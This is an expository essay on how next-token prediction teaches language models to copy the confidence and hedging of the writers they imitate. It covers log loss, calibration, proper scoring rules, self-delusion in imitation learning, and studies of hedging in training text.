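# Whose Uncertainty a Language Model Learns to Express

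## Next-token prediction and the ways a model can show uncertainty

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. People ask them about medicine, law, history and computer code, and the replies contain signals of confidence, such as "certainly", "I think", "about 80% sure", or a statement with no qualification. A reader who cannot check the answer has to rely on these signals. How reliable they are depends on how a model comes to produce them, starting with its training.

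### How training works

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model is trained on a very large collection of text. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure looks up the probability it gave to the token the writer used. The writer may be a person, including a paid annotator, or another model.

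The penalty at each position is the log loss: minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69. At 0.1 it pays 2.30, and at 0.01 it pays 4.61. For a whole text of n tokens the penalties add up, and Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, give the quantity that training minimises, which in expanded form is

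Loss = −E[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ]

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and E is the average over the training texts. The training procedure repeatedly draws a small batch of the texts and slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. A modern model has between a billion and a trillion parameters.

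The result is a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as approximating the distribution of its training text. It has no particular habit of answering questions, and may well follow one with another, because questions often come in lists.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of requests, using the same log loss as before on a much smaller set of text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training shifts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses in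 place of human judges. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places that step between fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, tuning on preferences teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment.

According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a November 2025 newsletter post about an open family of models, the developers began with supervised fine-tuning, then used a preference-tuning method called DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For two of their recipes, they distilled from other language models, training on those models' outputs. So the phrasing a model learns sometimes reflects another model's habits of sounding sure or unsure.

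### Confidence in the words and confidence in the probabilities

Suppose a user asks a model, "In which year was the bridge built?" The model can show uncertainty in the words of its reply. "Probably 1911" expresses less confidence than "1911", and "1911, I'm 80% sure" gives the confidence as a number. The stated confidence of a text is how sure it makes its author sound, in words or in numbers. A confidence marker is a word or phrase that raises or lowers stated confidence, and a hedge is a marker that lowers it, like "probably" or "I think".

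Uncertainty can also lie in the probabilities behind the reply. A model typically produces text by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has assigned, so asking the same question a hundred times may produce different years. The answer probability is the total probability of one answer across all the ways of wording it. A user can't see this probability from a single reply.

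An invented model with only six possible replies is enough to show how the two come apart:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "1911." | 0.30 |
| "It opened in 1911." | 0.25 |
| "The bridge dates from 1911." | 0.20 |
| "Probably 1911." | 0.05 |
| "1912." | 0.12 |
| "It opened in 1912." | 0.08 |

The answer probability of 1911 is 0.80 and that of 1912 is 0.20. Yet 95 replies in 100 contain no hedge, including every reply that gives 1912. Someone who receives an unhedged "1912" can't tell from it that the same model would have answered 1911 four times out of five. A model can also hedge when its answers barely vary. For example, it might write "I'm not sure, but I believe it was 1911" in 99 replies out of 100.

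The table's probabilities can also make the model seem more uncertain about the date than it is. No single reply has a probability above 0.30, but most of that spread is over phrasing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem for earlier models: "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but because probabilities must sum to one, each wording takes some from the other. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, distinguished uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the claim itself. A model's token probabilities represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, whereas a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is unsure about the vaccine.

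When an answer has few possible wordings, adding up their probabilities removes this mixture. A complex claim has too many paraphrases to list, so researchers instead estimate the answer's probability by sampling many replies and grouping those that mean the same thing. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this method in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, and give "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" as two forms of one answer. They also caution that the underlying probabilities reflect how plausible an answer is under the training text, which may differ from how likely it is to be true.

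The probability of an answer's tokens also depends on the text before them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed, and measured its probability after different prompts, using the geometric mean over tokens so that long answers did not score low merely for their length. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Most of the effect on their comparisons came from the instruction in the prompt. The reason is probably again wording. Without an instruction to be brief, a chat model tends to open with a full sentence, so a bare "1911" is an improbable way to begin even if the model would give no other year. A token probability therefore means little unless the prompt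 is reported with it.

The gap between words and probabilities appears in real models. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply with the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The required format left no room for "probably", but the model could have declined to answer. Three replies are too few to measure an answer's probability, but they make a strong preference for one date unlikely. If one date had a 90% probability, three different dates would appear less than 3% of the time. The variation between replies showed uncertainty that none of them expressed. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a larger-scale audit of small models, found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average confidence computed from token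 probabilities for the same questions.

### Calibration and scoring

So far nothing has settled which of the two signals a user should trust, or whether either is any good. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Confidence is calibrated if, for every level p, a share p of the answers given with confidence p is correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The test applies to both stated confidence and answer probability, and a model can pass on one and fail on the other. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated when confidence is measured by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning.

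Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 of them right, and gives the other 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The model is calibrated at the 60% level but overconfident by 10 percentage points at the 90% level, where only 80% of its answers are correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these two gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which here is 5 points. Calibration can only be measured over groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

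Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, and describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

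The Brier score, which responds to both, comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed squaring the difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. In the form now common for right and wrong answers, the score is the average of (p − outcome)², and lower is better. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, they counted "medium" as 0.5, so a correct answer with medium confidence scored (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

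In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another gets the best score, 0.21, by saying 30% every day. Saying 20% every day scores 0.22, and always saying "no rain" scores 0.30. Brier's published figures are twice as large because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain. On his scale, the constant 30% scored 0.42 and the constant 20% scored 0.44, while the actual forecasts in his example, which did distinguish between days, scored 0.19. Brier remarked that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

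The Brier score owes this to a property that statisticians call propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer is correct with probability q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

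The first term on the right does not depend on what the model states. The second is the price of misstating, and it vanishes only at p = q. Log loss is strictly proper too. Some natural-looking scores are not. Gneiting and Raftery give the linear score, whose reward is simply the probability placed on whatever happened, and note that it encourages overstatement. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalties are as follows, where the linear penalty is one minus the linear reward:

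| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier score and log loss are lowest at 70%. The linear penalty keeps falling as the stated probability rises to 100%, so training on it would push a model towards claiming certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

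Next-token prediction already uses a strictly proper scoring rule, but it scores forecasts of which token the writer put next. In the first table, the model gave 0.05 to a reply that opens with "Probably". That number may be an excellent forecast of how often writers hedge at such a point. If the bridge dated from 1890 instead, a Brier score on the year would change, but the log loss on "Probably" would stay the same. This raises the question of whose uncertainty a model has been trained to report when it writes "I'm not sure".

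## The argument that imitation copies the writer's confidence

When someone writes "I'm not sure" on a web page, the words describe that person's knowledge. A language model trained on the page learns to predict those words without access to whatever made the person unsure. If the training succeeds, the model will hedge about as often as writers do in similar contexts, whether or not it can answer correctly.

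Researchers call this kind of training imitation learning. A learner sees what an expert did in many situations and learns to do the same. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) applies this description to language models, with the training text as "expert demonstrations" of human behaviour. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, the learner predicts the expert's action from what the learner observes, and next-token prediction does this with words. This method runs into problems when the expert observed something that the learner cannot see.

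### Deriving the claim

Write c for the text so far, x for a possible continuation, and h for everything that influenced the writer but does not appear in c. A person writing about a bridge may remember its opening date, have an encyclopedia open, or have no idea. Whatever part of h the writer can use and the model cannot is extra information. The probability of a continuation is then a sum over the possibilities:

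P(x | c) = Σₕ P(h | c) · P(x | c, h)

The first factor is the share of writers in context c who are in state h, and the second is how likely a writer in that state is to continue with x. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the same sum for language models. Its hidden variable covers a writer's intention, emotional state and anything else the text does not reveal.

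Because log loss is strictly proper, the model's average loss in this context is lowest when its own probabilities, q(x | c), equal P(x | c) for every continuation. Adding up all the continuations that contain a hedge then gives

q(hedge | c) = Σₕ P(h | c) · P(hedge | c, h)

which is the share of writers in context c who hedge. The model's own knowledge appears nowhere in it.

A real model cannot reach this optimum everywhere, because it cannot memorise every fact. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) considers this case. For each question, a calibrated model gives the average of the writers' answers over all the questions it cannot tell apart. If it cannot tell a bridge that opened in 1911 from one that opened in 1912, it spreads its probability over both years. This averaging can leave the hedging rate unchanged. A model can learn how often people hedge about bridge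 dates from thousands of pages, while the date of one small bridge may appear on two or three. It can therefore learn how confident people sound about a subject long before it learns the facts that made them confident.

The sum also describes how the model writes. Drawing x from P(x | c) gives the same results as first drawing a state h from P(h | c) and then writing what a person in that state would write. Ortega and colleagues point out this equivalence for actions in general. In the bridge example, the model in effect guesses what the writer had read, then writes with the assurance of someone who had read it. An engineer with the construction records on her desk writes "It opened in 1911." A model without the records guesses a year and copies her flat phrasing, so nothing in the reply shows that the year is a guess.

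Imitation also affects whether a model asks for information. A programmer who can see an error log has no reason to ask for it, so a model that imitates her won't ask the user for the log and will proceed as though it had read it.

When the writer knows less than the model, imitation makes the model express too much doubt. On a forum where beginners identify mushrooms, the typical reply might be "maybe a chanterelle?" A model that has also learned from field guides would reproduce the beginners' doubt and mistakes if it predicted the forum perfectly. Excessive doubt is usually less dangerous than false assurance, but it makes the model look more ignorant than it is and leads to needless checks. The same model can have both problems in different subjects.

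Some evidence suggests that real models match a weaker writer's level less easily than a perfect predictor would. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models prompted to act as struggling students could not effectively suppress their knowledge. The experiments used only prompts, with no examples of real students' errors, so they don't show how a model would behave after training on such errors.

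The writer and the model can also have the same information but differ in what they can work out from it. Someone good at mental arithmetic writes that 37 × 48 is 1,776 without using a calculator. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic but has a calculator will learn from such text not to use it. In the derivation, h then stands for the result of a calculation that the writer completed and the model did not.

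The extra information held by the person being imitated does no harm if the model can reconstruct it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives general conditions for this and illustrates them with a stylised example, in which a self-driving car learns from human drivers but has no microphone. The human driver reacts to car horns, which depend on the positions of cars in front, behind and to the side. A learner with cameras on all three can work out when a horn would sound and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, every possible policy succeeds only half the time, while the human driver always succeeds. By analogy, a model that imitates someone reading from a document needs either the document or enough in its memory to substitute for it.

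The argument is about when a model hedges, and it doesn't rule out learning the wording of hedges from people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that communicating uncertainty in an intuitive and trustworthy way requires some imitation of how people use language. A model could follow that advice and still use its own knowledge to decide when to write "probably".

### A hundred questions

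In a hypothetical example, writers answer 90% of questions about the year a bridge opened without hedging, always correctly, and hedge on the other 10%. A model trained on their text knows the answers to 40 out of 100 such questions. For each of the other 60, it can only narrow the date to a 20-year span, so it gives each year in that span a probability of 5%. We assume for now that whether writers hedge on a question is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer.

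| | Model knows (40) | Model guesses (60) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answers | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Flat answers that are right | 36 | 2.7 | 38.7 |
| Hedged answers | 4 | 6 | 10 |

On average, 38.7 of the 90 unhedged answers are right, or 43%. When people used the same phrasing, they were right 100% of the time. The model's hedges don't help a reader spot wrong answers, because it hedges 10% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong.

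More training on the same kind of text would not correct this. If someone altered the model to hedge on 90% of the questions it was guessing at, the writers' text on those questions would still be flat 90% of the time. At the point where a reply becomes either flat or hedged, the original model's average log loss is 0.33 and the altered model's is 2.08. Training would therefore push the altered model back towards flat answers.

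The model's answer probabilities are calibrated. It gives each guessed year 5%, and such guesses are right 5% of the time. This fits the finding that base models tend to be well calibrated in this way. The model has the information it would need to hedge well, but next-token prediction does not train it to put that information into words.

### Taking its own guess as evidence

If the model keeps writing after it gives a year, that guess becomes part of the context for what follows. In the training text, writers who stated "It opened in 1911" without a hedge knew the date, and their later sentences agreed with it. So even though the model gave 1911 a probability of 5% before writing it, the best prediction of the next sentence treats 1911 as settled. The model might add, also without a hedge, that the bridge was three years old when the First World War began.

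Ortega and colleagues analyse this using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, without being told the location, learns that the expert opens each box half the time. It also learns that a prize follows every choice. When the model itself picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance of finding one is one half.

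Writing θ for the location of the prize and a for the chosen box, the mistaken inference and the correct one are

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ)  and  P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The first inference treats the choice as evidence about the location, which is correct when the expert chooses. In the second, do(a) means that the choice came from outside the expert's reasoning, so the factor P(a | θ) drops out and the model remains as uncertain as it was. Ortega and colleagues call the first a self-delusion when the model applies it to its own actions.

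They also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert being imitated chose the best arm 60% of the time. Over 20 rounds, an imitator that treated its own earlier choices as the expert's tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong arm. An imitator that didn't count its own choices as evidence settled on the best arm in all three.

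Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give an example closer to everyday use. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and the model is unsure but guesses "Maxwell". Its next prediction is based on text that names Maxwell as the author, so the model may commit further to the guess. They stress that a larger model or more of the same data would not remove the problem, because even a perfect predictor of the training text would have it.

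Further training can help if the data records how the model's own choices turned out. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a game in which players set 15 switches to open a padlock. The first ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The last five varied, and only the expert players knew them. After training on expert play, the model tended to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, regardless of how it had set them. The researchers then trained it on its own games, marked as failures when it had not found the code. Their measure of the gap between predicted and true outcomes fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of games the model solved barely changed, from 16% to 17%.

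A padlock game shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much it matters in a large language model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring that in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running sum over many turns, looking up each number in a list supplied with the task, and replaced some of the earlier answers in the conversation with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This affected even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors.

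Here the hidden variable seems to be the skill of whoever produced the text. A history full of mistakes looks like the work of someone who makes mistakes, so the model makes more of them. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning and reason at length before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training may orient a model towards success at the task and away from continuing the text, or that the models may work out each turn afresh. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a fault of pure imitation may not persist unchanged in current reasoning models.

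### Shared difficulty

The hundred-question example relied on the unrealistic assumption that people's doubts are unrelated to the model's ignorance. People tend to be unsure about obscure facts, and models have trouble with them too because few documents mention them. Suppose 50 of the questions are about famous bridges and 50 are about obscure ones. Writers hedge on 5% of the famous ones and 30% of the obscure ones. The model knows 70% of the answers in the first group and 10% in the second, which is still 40 answers in all.

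| | Famous (50) | Obscure (50) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model knows | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Hedges on answers it knows | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Hedges on answers it guesses | 0.75 | 13.5 | 14.25 |

The model now hedges on 8% of the answers it knows and 24% of those it doesn't, so a hedge raises the chance that the model is guessing from 60% to 81%. Pure imitation can therefore produce partly informative hedges, so finding them in a model does not prove that it has learned to report on itself. Unhedged answers are only slightly more reliable than before, with about 47% of them right, compared with 43%.

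All of the information in the model's hedges comes from the type of question. Among the obscure bridges, the model hedges on 30% of the dates it knows and 30% of those it doesn't. A second model that knew a different set of five dates would hedge on the same questions at the same rates.

Improving the model makes the copied hedges worse warnings. Suppose a larger model learns 90% of the famous dates and 60% of the obscure ones. The writers' text has not changed, so the model still hedges 17.5 times in 100. But about 11 of those hedges, or 64%, now fall on dates it has learned.

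Older models were much more accurate on famous subjects than on obscure ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% with about ten such documents to above 55% with ten thousand. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many such documents.

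More recent models show the same pattern, with qualifications. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which tested long answers about rivers, natural disasters and cars, GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known items and from 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a different pattern for GPT-5.4. As subjects became more popular, the share of known facts it produced rose from 0.24 to 0.39, but the share of its statements that were correct stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. On obscure subjects, the model left out more but was about as accurate. The bridge example does not allow for this third option besides flat guessing and hedging.

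"Knowing" an answer has also become harder to define. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked ordinary questions. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. So a model may know a date with reasoning switched on and miss it with reasoning switched off. Writers' hedges cannot track that difference, because nothing in the writers' text corresponds to it.

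Beyond factual recall, the overlap between what people and models find hard is moderate at best. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of test questions from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets, then compared these estimates with human-based measures such as school grade, number of reasoning steps and answer length. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, and many were near zero or negative. Several of these measures only crudely reflect what people find hard, which probably lowers the correlations. *RIDE* (2025) used a more direct measure, ratings of competition mathematics problems on a scale made for human contestants, and found a correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and the average accuracy of 35 models.

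The strongest models can do well on some items that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three had missed and 47% of those that all three had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed, so if it copied human doubt on them, it would greatly understate its own accuracy. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) studied the marking of short exam answers and found that agreement between human markers did not reliably predict how well models agreed with them.

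These studies compare difficulty, but the argument depends on hedging. Difficulty and hedging can differ because the sum in the derivation runs over the people who wrote the text, and those people chose their subjects. Most people know nothing about an obscure bridge in Norway, but the person who wrote a page about it may be a local historian with no doubts. If writers hedged on 30% of the famous bridges and only 5% of the obscure ones, the first model would hedge more often on the answers it knew (27%) than on those it didn't (11%). Shared difficulty makes copied hedges informative only where the people who write about hard subjects also sound less sure.

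### When the speaker is an AI

Unlike an anonymous web page, a chat assistant's context usually identifies the writer as an AI, and one might expect a good predictor to adjust its predictions accordingly. The probabilities in the derivation depend on the context c, and including "the following reply comes from an AI assistant" in that context changes which writers are plausible. Douglas and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe a language model's output as a weighted mixture of all the agents that fit the context. If human experts get less weight and AI systems get more, the output should also reflect less of the human experts' confidence.

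A model imitating an AI speaker would copy the confidence of whoever wrote the AI replies in its training text, including earlier assistants, novelists imagining robots, and annotators writing on an assistant's behalf. Suppose those replies hedge on 20% of questions about dates. A model that predicts them well will also hedge on 20%, but the label "AI" gives it no information about which dates it knows. Its pretraining text was collected before it existed, so that text contains no record of its successes and failures. The text may contain general statements, such as that language models often get obscure dates wrong. A model could use these to hedge more on obscure dates, which would be an improvement, but its hedging would still depend on the type of question rather than on whether it knows the particular answer.

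A conversation can supply more specific evidence. If a user has already corrected the model on four Norwegian bridges, a fifth unhedged answer is a less plausible continuation. Ortega and colleagues note more generally that delusions shrink when the observations are highly informative about the hidden variable. How much this helps depends on whether informative feedback arrives before the answer that needs a hedge, and a single question and answer includes no such feedback.

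### When the writer is another model

Much recent training text comes from language models, whose knowledge may be closer to the learner's than any person's. But if a much larger model wrote the text, the problem is largely the same in principle. The larger model can recall more dates and states them without hedging, and the smaller model learns to do the same without learning all the dates. The gap between the writer's knowledge and the learner's is even wider when a teacher model was shown the solution before it wrote.

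The most favourable case is a model that learns from its own output, because it has at least as much information as the writer. But the derivation still applies, and the model now copies its own earlier confidence. In the bridge example, the model gave flat answers to 90% of the questions it was guessing at. If it trains on that text alone, it minimises log loss by continuing to give flat answers to 90% of them. Ortega and colleagues draw this conclusion about a web filled with a model's own writing, where learning from it again only confirms the model's delusions.

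The padlock experiment also included training a model on its own output, which reduced the delusion. This worked because each game recorded whether the lock had opened, so the model could learn that its own settings of the last five switches usually failed. A model can't learn this from text in which it states a date with nothing to show whether the date was right, so training on model-written text is not enough by itself. If developers first discard the wrong answers, or mark which ones were wrong, the text carries information about what that model gets right.

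Even then, a model can learn that a guess is likely to be wrong without learning to express that uncertainty. The padlock model got better at predicting what would happen after its choice, but nothing in the game required it to express uncertainty beforehand.

### Predicting answers in pairs

A model can give "1911" a probability of 5% for two different reasons. If the question is when a bridge opened, a model that gives 20 years 5% each lacks the information to pick the right one. If the request is to name any year from 1901 to 1920, a model with the same probabilities may have nothing more to learn, because people's answers vary that way. Training on one answer per question does not separate these cases, but Johnson and colleagues showed that training on two answers per question does.

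Johnson and colleagues' method needs two independent answers to each question from people who know how to answer it. The model is trained with ordinary log loss to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Seeing the first answer helps it predict the second only if it hasn't already learned how people answer the question, in which case it does better by copying. They call this cheating and compare it to a student peeking at a neighbour's paper.

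When the trained model is in use, no expert answer is available to peek at. The model's own answer y takes that place, and the measure of confidence is the ratio

C(y) = P(first answer is y) / P(second answer is y, given that the first was y)

A ratio of 1 means that the extra look changed nothing. In the bridge example, where informed writers all give the correct year, an ideal model would produce these values:

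| Question | P("1911") at first | P("1911") after seeing "1911" | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year, model knows it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening year, model guesses | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Any year from 1901 to 1920 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same answer probability but very different ratios. The method uses the same inference that caused the self-delusion. A model that treats its own guess as an expert's answer becomes certain of it, and a larger jump in certainty means it had less information before.

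Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the share of its answers that no expert would give is at most one minus the average ratio. For the guessed dates, that limit is 95%, exactly the share that would be wrong.

The method was tested on a small language model trained to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. Early digits came up more often in training than later ones. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.07 for "It is spelled T H R E E" and 0.53 for the safer "That's an even number". Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below one minus the ratio, as the theory predicts. But some ratios came out above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and the most extreme ones tended to follow a garbled first answer.

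In another test, a model learned from experts who crossed a frozen lake and always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Plain imitation would have led it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With a filter that rejected routes whose ratio was far from 1, the model took the shortcut across the lake when it could see the patch and went around when it couldn't.

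These results narrow the original claim. Log loss on human demonstrations can teach a model something about its own ignorance, provided the demonstrations come in suitable pairs. Ordinary text rarely supplies such pairs. Even two replies in a forum thread usually don't qualify, because the second person has read the first reply. The largest model in these tests had 85 million parameters. Johnson and colleagues left large language models to future work and suggested that developers could collect paired answers for fine-tuning.

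The ratio also measures the model's distance from the writers, which is the same as its distance from the truth only when the writers are right. If nearly everyone gives the same wrong year for a bridge, the model can learn that year and gain nothing from peeking, leaving the ratio close to 1.

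## What human text teaches about confident and hesitant wording

If a model learns to hedge where writers hedge, its hedges will reflect every reason people have for hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of research on how people and machines express uncertainty, lists several reasons that have little to do with doubt. People hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. They hedge more when the consequences are serious and when they don't want the blame for a mistake. Someone can say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" while being certain that you did. People also overstate their confidence to persuade others.

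Sincere hedges are imprecise too. In studies the review cites, people used "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%, and understood it just as loosely. The meaning also shifts with the subject. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when both conditions were equally common.

The hundred-question example assumed that writers who don't hedge are always right, but real writers who don't hedge are sometimes wrong. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe overconfidence as a long-observed human tendency. They add that people and language models given the same task both tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Imitation would explain the resemblance, but Steyvers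 and Peters mention training data as only one possible cause. Whatever the cause, a model that imitated an overconfident writer would sound too confident even if it knew everything the writer knew.

In some kinds of text, writers who know more hedge more. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast world events and can add written justifications. They ranked 2,284 forecasters by Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person chose, and compared the 500 best with the 500 worst. The best forecasters expressed uncertainty in a larger share of their sentences. "It seems unlikely" and "it is likely" were among the phrases most indicative of this group, and classifiers given only the text told the two groups apart about 70% of the time. The study compared people, so it doesn't show whether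 individual forecasters hedged more on the forecasts they got wrong. Still, a model that predicts such text well would associate hedging with better forecasters.

### Certain questions and hesitant answers

A similar pattern may explain an odd result with older models. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) inserted 50 phrases between a trivia question and the model's answer. After "What is the capital of France?", for example, the prompt continued with "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and the model completed the sentence. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases of low certainty and 40% of the time after phrases of high certainty.

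On TriviaQA, one of the sets, GPT-3 scored 63% with no inserted phrase, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's". "Online says it's" raised the score to 66%, a gain of seven questions in 200. Verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that whatever follows is true, caused most of the loss in accuracy. On questions about capital cities, GPT-3 scored 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases.

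The gap in scores between hedges and expressions of certainty was smaller in stronger models. It was 7.6 percentage points in GPT-3 and 2.9 in GPT-4, which scored 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after expressions of certainty. The smallest of the six models tested did no better after hedges.

Zhou and her co-authors looked for a cause in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They counted the confidence markers in its pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The table gives the counts per million words and lists the most common phrase of each kind separately.

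| Marker | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| All certainty markers | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Other certainty markers | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| All hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Other hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |

People asking for help used certainty markers more than twice as often as people answering, and people answering used hedges about twice as often as people asking. In the derivation, an inserted phrase is part of the context c, so it changes which writers are plausible. If "I'm certain" usually comes from someone with a problem to solve, a good predictor will give more weight to what such a person would write next, including wrong guesses. After a hedge, it will give more weight to what a person with an answer would write. The model's accuracy would then fall after "I'm certain" even though it contains the same information as before.

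This explanation fits hedges better than certainty markers. Hedges are about twice as common in answers even without "I think", but certainty markers other than "I know" are equally common in questions and answers. "I know" probably often introduces background, as in "I know how to open the file, but". It also isn't one of the 50 inserted phrases, although "We know it's" is. Forms of "I'm sure" and "I'm certain" are only slightly more common in questions, at 26.7 per million words against 20.3 in answers, and "it must be" is almost twice as common in answers.

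Individual posts give the explanation some further support. In a hand-coded sample, Zhou and colleagues found 34 questions that used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance or to claim membership of a group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In 25 answers, "I think" softened an instruction or a correction. They also ruled out one rival explanation, that the harmful phrases were just rare, because a phrase's predictability had almost no correlation with accuracy after it (−0.03). They did not train a model on text with the pattern removed, which would have been the direct test. The Pile is also a stand-in for these models' training text, which OpenAI has not published.

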